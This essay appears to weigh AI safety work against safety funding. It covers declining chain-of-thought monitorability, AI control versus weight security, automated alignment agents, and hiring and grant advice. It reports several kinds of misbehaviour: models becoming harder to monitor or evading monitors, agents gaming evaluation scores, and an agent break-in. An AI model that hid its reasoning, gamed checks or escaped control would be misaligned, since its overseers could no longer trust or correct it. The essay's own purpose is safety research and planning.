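Every token of reasoning uses computing power and makes the user wait. If a developer penalises long reasoning, the model will tend to stop writing out the steps it can do internally, and a monitor may have needed those steps. Astra is the clearest example of how short reasoning affects monitoring. Most of its decline came from chains of thought that were short or empty, though that doesn't show that a length penalty was responsible.

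Models can also write out less of their reasoning even when nobody asks them to be brief. OpenAI's November study found that models can do more without written reasoning if they were better at predicting text before reinforcement learning. Developers who keep improving pretraining will therefore weaken one of the main reasons models write their reasoning down.

One remedy is to use a smaller model and let it reason for longer. Guan and colleagues found that this can match a larger model's ability and make monitoring easier, but requires more computing. Suppose a large model costs $10 per million tokens and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, while a small one costs $4 per million and needs 5,000. The small model then costs two cents per problem, twice as much as the large one, which adds up for a company with millions of customers.

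### Designs that reason in numbers

When a model writes a word and reads it back, it passes on only a little of its internal state. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries about 17 bits of information, while a list of 10,000 internal numbers at 16 bits each can hold 160,000 bits. Some researchers have therefore built models, such as Meta's COCONUT, that feed the internal numbers back directly. Other models run the same layers several times before writing anything. A model that runs 100 layers eight times can take up to 800 steps in a row between one word and the next.

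These designs weaken the argument that a model must write down its work on hard problems. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that models can think longer before producing each token. Forkast calls Astra's design "recurrent depth", though its account is less reliable than OpenAI's own documents.

OpenAI is quite confident that a change of architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. But its November study found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing. Both can be true, because a new design could reduce how much a model has to write without making it better at following instructions about the text. Outsiders can't yet tell how much of Astra's decline came from its design.

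### What developers were asked to do, and what they did

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a company might go back to an earlier version of the model. A company that chose a design without readable reasoning might explain why in the system card.

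The paper accepted that some loss of readability could be justified, for example if training on the reasoning made a model far better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor. It made no recommendation about showing users the raw reasoning, because embarrassing passages could lead a company to train the model to make its reasoning look harmless.

OpenAI has largely met the first two requests. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the company's test datasets and the code for scoring them. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra include results, and the company published Astra's scores even though they were worse than the previous model's.

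It is harder to judge whether OpenAI has met the third request. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving monitorability a "core goal" of its research programme, but the company still released Astra widely and defended the decision by citing Astra's better results on alignment tests. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have received fewer flags partly because it is harder to monitor.

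OpenAI also said it would not accept further decline beyond a certain limit unless it found new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It promised to explain its approach later. GPT-6.2 Astra, released that autumn, was even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Without a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether that release came close to it.

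The 2025 paper's senior authors included staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who signed as individuals. Both companies have also contributed research. Anthropic published its hint tests a few months before the paper, and Emmons was at Google DeepMind when he signed it. The Frontier Model Forum's brief is closer to a joint position. It warns that technical and commercial pressures could end useful monitoring and recommends more research and common standards, but it doesn't commit any company to a minimum score.

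Some researchers want companies to make firmer promises. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that companies should not do anything that further reduces monitorability while they still depend on it for safety. Balesni had been working on commitments between companies. Financial Express reports that OpenAI replied that it agreed an industry-wide commitment was needed. As with weight security, a company that accepts extra costs alone could lose customers. An agreement could therefore help, but only if companies can check that their rivals are keeping it.

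Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* suggests that companies report roughly how many steps in a row each of their strongest models can take without producing readable text. The reports would cover every general-purpose model, including research prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. An outside evaluator could verify the reports without seeing the models' designs, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements.

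### Who can do the work

| Work | Who can do it | What seems to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing designs and length penalties, and keeping reasoning away from graders | Company staff | People with authority to delay a training run |
| Finding out why monitorability fell | Company staff with versions saved throughout training | Experienced researchers |
| Building tests and studying open models | Universities, nonprofits and individuals | People who can establish what a model really did |
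| Testing the newest closed models | Outside evaluators with permission | Access to raw reasoning, and freedom to analyse it |
| Checking reports about model designs | Independent evaluators | Agreement from the companies |

The clearest shortage of people is inside the companies. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was still investigating why Astra had gained so much control over its reasoning. Korbak had been looking for the cause of the drop in monitorability, and Balesni also worked on the subject, but by early October both no longer worked there. A replacement needs to know how a frontier company trains its models, and few people learn that outside one. Hiring would not be enough if managers could ignore what the new researcher found.

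Outsiders more often lack access. AISI had Astra's raw reasoning, but for a time OpenAI asked it to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). More staff at AISI would not have solved that problem. A company may have good reasons to keep raw reasoning off a rival's servers, but an evaluator could avoid using those servers by running an open model on its own machines.

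Useful work on open models needs no such permission. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty after reading the reasoning

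A reader who thinks an answer is equally likely to be safe or unsafe has one bit of uncertainty. If reading the model's reasoning makes them 90% sure of one or the other, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplied about 0.53 bits.

The method was tested on three models whose monitorability had been deliberately damaged, and monitorability improved in all three. One model had learned to compress its reasoning, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on artificial documents. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from undamaged models.

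The training uses no monitor, so it doesn't directly train the model to fool one. But it does reward the text, and a false explanation can still predict the answer well. A model like Astra may also write little because it no longer needs to write more, which is a different problem from a habit that training has damaged. A company would have to test the method on its own models, so an outside team with a useful method also needs a contact inside the company who will try it.

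### How much to depend on readable reasoning

Hobbhahn would accept up to double the running cost in ordinary uses to keep a model's reasoning readable. The small model that costs two cents per problem would be just within that limit. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, he also wanted hundreds of tests of faithfulness and less effort on designs such as COCONUT.

OpenAI's results give his position some support. Much of Astra's decline came from writing less, so paying for longer reasoning might reverse some of it, though not all. A model that has to write more might also just add padding.

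Hobbhahn said his view would change significantly if intensive reinforcement learning led models to develop a language that people couldn't easily understand. He would then want the company to tell others at once and put serious effort into decoding it. This hasn't happened with Astra, whose raw reasoning AISI could generally follow. But reasoning that a model doesn't write down is as useless to a monitor as reasoning in a private language, so the case for Hobbhahn's fallback, control methods that don't need readable reasoning, is already stronger.

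Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, favors relying less on models' written reasoning, though he considers it useful now and perhaps critical. Developers adopted it because it made models better at hard tasks, and he expects them to choose capability if it conflicts with readability. He also thinks no developer can make a model write down all its thinking, because a model does a great deal of computation just to read a prompt or produce one word. He finds it inconsistent to expect rapid progress in AI while counting on models to remain bad at deception.

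He would put more effort into tools that read a model's internal states. He admits that an interpretability researcher might be expected to say this, and he isn't confident that the present tools will be good enough. Soon after the Hugging Face break-in, he bet that the agents had described their actions in their reasoning, and said that if the agents hadn't, researchers should radically rethink monitoring a model's reasoning. The agents often did write down their intentions, so the July evidence favours monitoring reasoning while it works.

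A later result supports his caution. Exame reports that AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in a simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses that the monitor accepted, or two closely related models may tend to miss the same problems. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or the reason the monitor did worse, and reasoning has helped monitors in other tests. Companies should therefore check whether a particular monitor does better with the reasoning before giving it access.

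The two men disagree less about methods than about what to rely on. Like Potts, Hobbhahn wants detectors that take little compute and look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. Their dispute matters more when a company has to decide whether to reject a more capable design because its reasoning would be harder to read. By Hobbhahn's argument, the company should reject it if what it gives up is within his limits. Potts doubts that such restrictions can last long and would prepare for their failure.

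### Hiring for a short period of readability

Nobody knows how long models' reasoning will stay readable enough to be useful. In its November study, OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, but the study's summary gives no date. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job. This is one commentator's judgement, but a year is soon enough to affect a hiring decision.

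If a new researcher takes six months to become productive, a one-year period leaves six months of useful work, while a three-year period leaves 30 months. Someone who starts a four-year doctorate in 2027 would finish after both periods had ended. A funder who expects a short period should therefore look for people who already know reinforcement learning or monitoring, and offer money they can use within weeks. Newcomers can still contribute through projects on open models that take a few months, because the results may arrive in time.

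If Hobbhahn is right, people who can slow the decline are especially valuable while models' reasoning is still readable. One might be an engineer who makes sure a grader doesn't score the model's reasoning, and another a researcher who persuades a company to reject a design that would make reasoning unreadable. If such a person keeps reasoning readable for six more months, that helps every monitor that depends on it, even if the person's skill is much less useful afterwards.

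If Potts is right, the field needs people who can build detectors for internal activity. Not every interpretability researcher would be suitable, but interpretability is one of the larger areas in the 2025 field count. Some of its researchers could move to live monitoring faster than a funder could train someone new, particularly if a company lets them work on its current models.

Under either view, hiring someone who can only read chains of thought would be risky. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly, as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Someone who can create realistic tests, establish what a model did and measure a monitor's mistakes will still be useful if the evidence changes from written reasoning to the model's internal activity.

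Hiring people to build better monitors isn't a close substitute for paying to keep reasoning readable. If readable reasoning doubled the running costs of a company that spends $500 million a year on its models, the company would pay another $500 million a year. At $1 million per person, that sum could employ 500 people, not far below the whole technical field in the 2025 count. No company could find that many suitable people in a year or two, so one that chose not to pay for readable reasoning could spend only a fraction of the savings on better monitors before it needed them.

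## Deciding where the next person or dollar should go

Ranking the areas separately and funding only the top one can be a mistake, because when several protections all have to work, the value of improving one depends on the state of the others. For example, a company whose models reason readably can still have its weights stolen, and good weight security doesn't stop an agent from sabotaging the company's research.

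### When several protections have to work

Suppose a company's weight security has a 0.4 chance of holding over the next few years, its control measures have a 0.8 chance, the two are independent, and either failure would be disastrous. The chance that both hold is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Improving security to 0.5 raises that chance to 0.40, a gain of 0.08, while improving control to 0.9 raises it only to 0.36, a gain of 0.04. If both improvements take the same money and staff time, the next person or dollar should go to the weaker of the two, which here is security.

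Equal improvements in control and security may not cost the same. If the budget that raises control by 0.1 would raise security by only 0.03, spending it on control adds 0.04 overall, while spending it on security adds 0.024. The 2025 survey's tractability scores make such a gap plausible for a small grant.

The answer also reverses if one protection backs up the other, as Hobbhahn thinks control does for monitoring of readable reasoning. If disaster happens only when both fail, the same two numbers give a 1 − (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.88 chance of avoiding it. Raising the weaker protection to 0.5 increases that chance to 0.90, while raising the stronger one to 0.9 increases it to 0.94. So before comparing two areas, it helps to ask whether a failure in just one would be disastrous.

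Safety cases don't fit either calculation well. They reduce risk mainly by changing decisions, such as whether to delay a training run, so they are worth most at a company whose leaders would act on a bad result.

### Whether AI agents will fill the gap

Training people is a poor investment if AI agents can soon do the missing work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues described agents that outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic summarized that work in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026). In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried the approach on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information.

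For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They started from a survey of the literature by other agents, then repeated four steps:

1. Choose a training method and write a short paper about it before seeing any results.
2. Submit the code to a monitor, which rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model.
3. Train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
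4. Get a score from a separate evaluator and share it with the other agents.

The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. For example, a model that went from 40% to 70% on a test closed half the gap. The evaluator combined three to five tests so that any method that failed to improve on all of them scored zero. It also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

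The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

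The comparison favours the agents, because the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods and kept the best. Some of that advantage is luck, since even if all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by three points, the top score would be about eight points above the average. In Anthropic's most striking figures, agents closed 85% of the deception gap and people closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of six human proposals. Anthropic also reports that the best automated method did 20% better than the best human one, which would put the best human idea between about 60% and 70%.

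I think the experiment is better evidence that agents can try many methods cheaply than that they have better ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. One researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. The chips and the work of building the tests cost extra.

In a trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, while the released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 had been working to improve its score on that same audit, so the result probably overstates how well it did. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements in either trial would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

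Cheating was found in 39 of the 1,601 automated attempts. Most of the cheating agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Using AI agents for more research would therefore make readable reasoning more valuable.

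### Which results agents can check

Letting an agent make 150 attempts is useful only if there is a reliable way to tell which ones worked. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call tasks "crisp" when experts can verify the result and "fuzzy" when there are no clear criteria. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because agents could then produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive. Training rewards work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

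Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so five of their studies that agree may be little better evidence than one. In physics, later experiments usually expose such an error, but an overconfident safety assessment might come to light only after a company had deployed a dangerous model.

| Area | What agents can check quickly | What still needs human judgement |
|---|---|---|
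| AI control | How many attacks a protocol catches in a simulated workplace | Whether the attackers resemble a real misaligned model |
| Faithful chains of thought | Scores on monitorability tests | Whether a higher score means the reasoning is more informative outside the test |
| Weight security | Whether an attack works, or a repair stops it | Unknown weaknesses, staff, buildings and suppliers |
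| Safety cases | Whether a figure matches its source, or a counter-example is real | Whether all the evidence together justifies the conclusion |

Chen and colleagues suggest control and monitorability benchmarks as future targets for their agents. Agents will probably automate the most work in these two areas, at least where the work improves a score on an existing test. They will probably automate the least work on safety cases, because Bowkis and colleagues count a safety case as an overall assessment of the kind people find hard to supervise. An agent could still help find flaws in a safety case, since a person can check a specific objection much more easily than a whole argument.

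### Other candidates for the most neglected work

Some people would put the next person outside these four areas. Chaver shortlists authorisation against misuse, controlling who may use a model's dangerous abilities. The best argument for it is that the other safeguards mostly don't address a customer who logs in normally and asks for help with an attack. If the company refuses everyone, it also turns away people trying to fix the weakness the attack would exploit. Reliable identity checks and permissions would let it help defenders without helping attackers, and very few people work on them. But companies can make money selling restricted abilities to approved customers, so they have a reason to build these systems themselves. The checks also can't prevent misuse once a comparable open-weight model is available.

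Judged by headcount, response to rogue deployments is perhaps the strongest case for more people or money, since Chaver found at most five contributors. This work matters when everything else has failed and an AI is running without permission. Someone then has to find the AI, cut off its computing power and work out whether it has copied itself. OpenAI's slowness to notice the Hugging Face break-in suggests that even basic planning and rehearsals could help. But much of this work overlaps with control and ordinary incident response, so far more than five people have relevant skills.

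The case for evaluations is different, because many people already work on them. Chaver considers tests of hacking ability relatively well resourced and doesn't make them a top priority. But Chen and colleagues' results make a good new test more valuable than it used to be, because agents can try hundreds of fixes for a failure, but only if a test measures it. New and rare failures often have no test. Chen and colleagues propose turning a few examples of a new failure into a realistic evaluation that the model can't easily recognise. I think this is a better use of time for someone with research skills than another monitoring experiment on an existing benchmark.

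### Money and hiring in 2026

Several of the largest grants in 2026 went to alignment research in general. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June, received $160 million from Coefficient Giving in July. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it their biggest technical safety grant yet, according to Pirate Wires (2026). Of that money, $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs, so even a group this well funded may not find enough people. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, will use its 300 million Canadian dollars to expand its research team and secure computing power. FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

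Britain has put public money into similar work. On 20 February 2026, the UK government announced £27 million for AISI's Alignment Project and the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to support ideas that people can pursue outside the frontier companies, as it explained in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. AISI is to get another £120 million, according to UA.News' *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats*. Nvidia promised British researchers $50 million worth of computing a year for five years to study the safety of agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*.

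These calls were open to applicants from outside the large organisations:

- Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance had a deadline of 25 January 2026. It appears to be where Chaver directed people who wanted to start security organisations.
- Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* (2026) offered up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and more, for projects of one to three years. It closed on 17 May.
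- Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from 24 August, offered up to $50,000 in credits for the company's training service, for safety research on open-weight models.
- AISI's *The Alignment Project* offered up to £1 million but closed to applications. AISI thought a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants.

Hiring is harder to track than funding. Companies fill some posts by moving their own staff, as Anthropic did with its 150 engineers, so job advertisements show only part of the demand. Chaver recommends applying directly to the organisations already working on her shortlist and talking to Heron, which advises people on careers in information security.

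### A mid-career security engineer

An engineer with ten years at a large cloud provider can contribute to both weight security and control by working on isolating AI agents. With the earlier chances of 0.4 for security and 0.8 for control, work that raised each by 0.07 would raise the joint chance by about 0.089, compared with 0.08 from raising security alone by 0.1. A job designing that isolation at a frontier company is probably the best default, provided the engineer would have enough authority to get it installed.

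The runner-up for the job could change this. If the engineer would do ten units of good a year at the company and the next-best candidate would do eight, taking the job adds only two. At an outside organisation that has searched for months without success, the same engineer might do only five, but all five would be extra. Asking how long the post has been open, and why, is therefore more useful than comparing the two employers' reputations.

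An engineer who knows hardware might do more good at a chip maker, and an engineer who has led teams could start one of the outside engineering groups that Chaver thinks are missing. Chaver also points out that security work depends less on how AI systems are built than interpretability does, which makes security a safer choice for someone who expects a different design to replace today's models.

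### A new machine-learning graduate

A new graduate competes with the thousands of people finishing fellowships, and now with AI agents that cost $4 an hour. Agents are already good at adjusting a training method until a benchmark score rises, so a career built on that work looks risky. It would be better to learn to build tests where the truth can be checked, such as a coding task where a program can verify whether the agent cheated. That skill is useful in control, chain-of-thought research and evaluations.

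Which of those three a graduate chooses probably matters less than who supervises them. Experienced mentors are scarce, and a graduate who works closely with a good one for a year will be more useful in any of the areas afterwards. A three-month project on an open model, perhaps paid for with credits like those from Thinking Machines, is a cheap way for a graduate to find out whether the work suits them. It also gives a possible mentor something to judge.

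A graduate who prefers networks and operating systems to experiments could spend several years in ordinary computer security before moving to model weight security. This makes sense if they expect the most dangerous AI in the 2030s, but not if they expect it by 2028. Safety cases would suit a graduate who enjoys finding flaws in arguments. However, the field has few junior posts and no established training, so it would be wise to get a job offer before specialising.

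### A funder with $10 million

Another $10 million would increase Resolution's grant by about 6%. The same sum could be far more noticeable in a small area, but probably not in hardware to protect weights. A sensible division, assuming $250,000 a year for each researcher or reviewer, might be:

- $4 million for eight independent reviewers of safety cases and monitoring for two years
- $3 million for six people to build realistic control tests that other groups can use
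- $2 million to help 20 experienced security engineers move into AI, at $100,000 each
- $1 million for urgent projects that nobody has thought of yet

Reviewers get the largest share because a philanthropic grant would let them work without relying on AI companies for their next contract. But if no company will show the reviewers its evidence, the funder should move most of the $4 million to control tests, which need less cooperation from companies.

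A group of funders willing to commit $50 million together could consider weight-protection hardware, which this budget is too small for. The $2 million for security engineers buys very little if they would have moved without it, so the funder should ask applicants what they will do if they don't get the grant.

The funder also has to decide how to find projects. One option is an open call, such as Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which is on another subject and has a deadline of 23 October 2026. It would divide about $10 million mostly into grants of between $100,000 and $2 million, with decisions within eight weeks. An open call works badly if nobody is ready to apply. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, grantmakers at Coefficient Giving also approach people and pitch neglected projects to them. Only a few dozen people worldwide work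 as AI safety grantmakers, so a funder without staff may need to pay for this search as well as for the projects.

### A company assigning twenty staff

Unlike most outsiders, a company can examine its own weaknesses before it chooses. Suppose it has 20 people to assign and accepts the estimates of 0.4 for security and 0.8 for control. Ten people would raise security to 0.5, but ten more would raise it only to 0.54. Ten people on control would raise control to 0.88. Putting all 20 on security gives a 0.54 × 0.8, or 0.432, chance that both work, while an even split gives 0.5 × 0.88, or 0.44. The difference is tiny, so the company shouldn't spend weeks arguing over the exact division.

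A team of 20 could reasonably start with nine people on isolation and access to the weights, six on monitoring and incident response, three on keeping reasoning readable, and two on safety cases. Six people are just enough to keep one desk staffed at all hours. The two safety-case writers would mostly collect evidence from the other 18 and look for gaps in it, and someone outside the group should try to prove them wrong.

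The company should change these numbers if it finds an obvious gap. If some training runs have no monitoring, it should add monitoring there before improving the monitors elsewhere. If the 20 are product engineers, most of them should go to security and monitoring, since work on readable reasoning requires experience training models, which few of them will have. If the company is about to choose the design of its next model, it should involve the people responsible for readable reasoning before deciding, since they may not be able to undo the choice afterwards.
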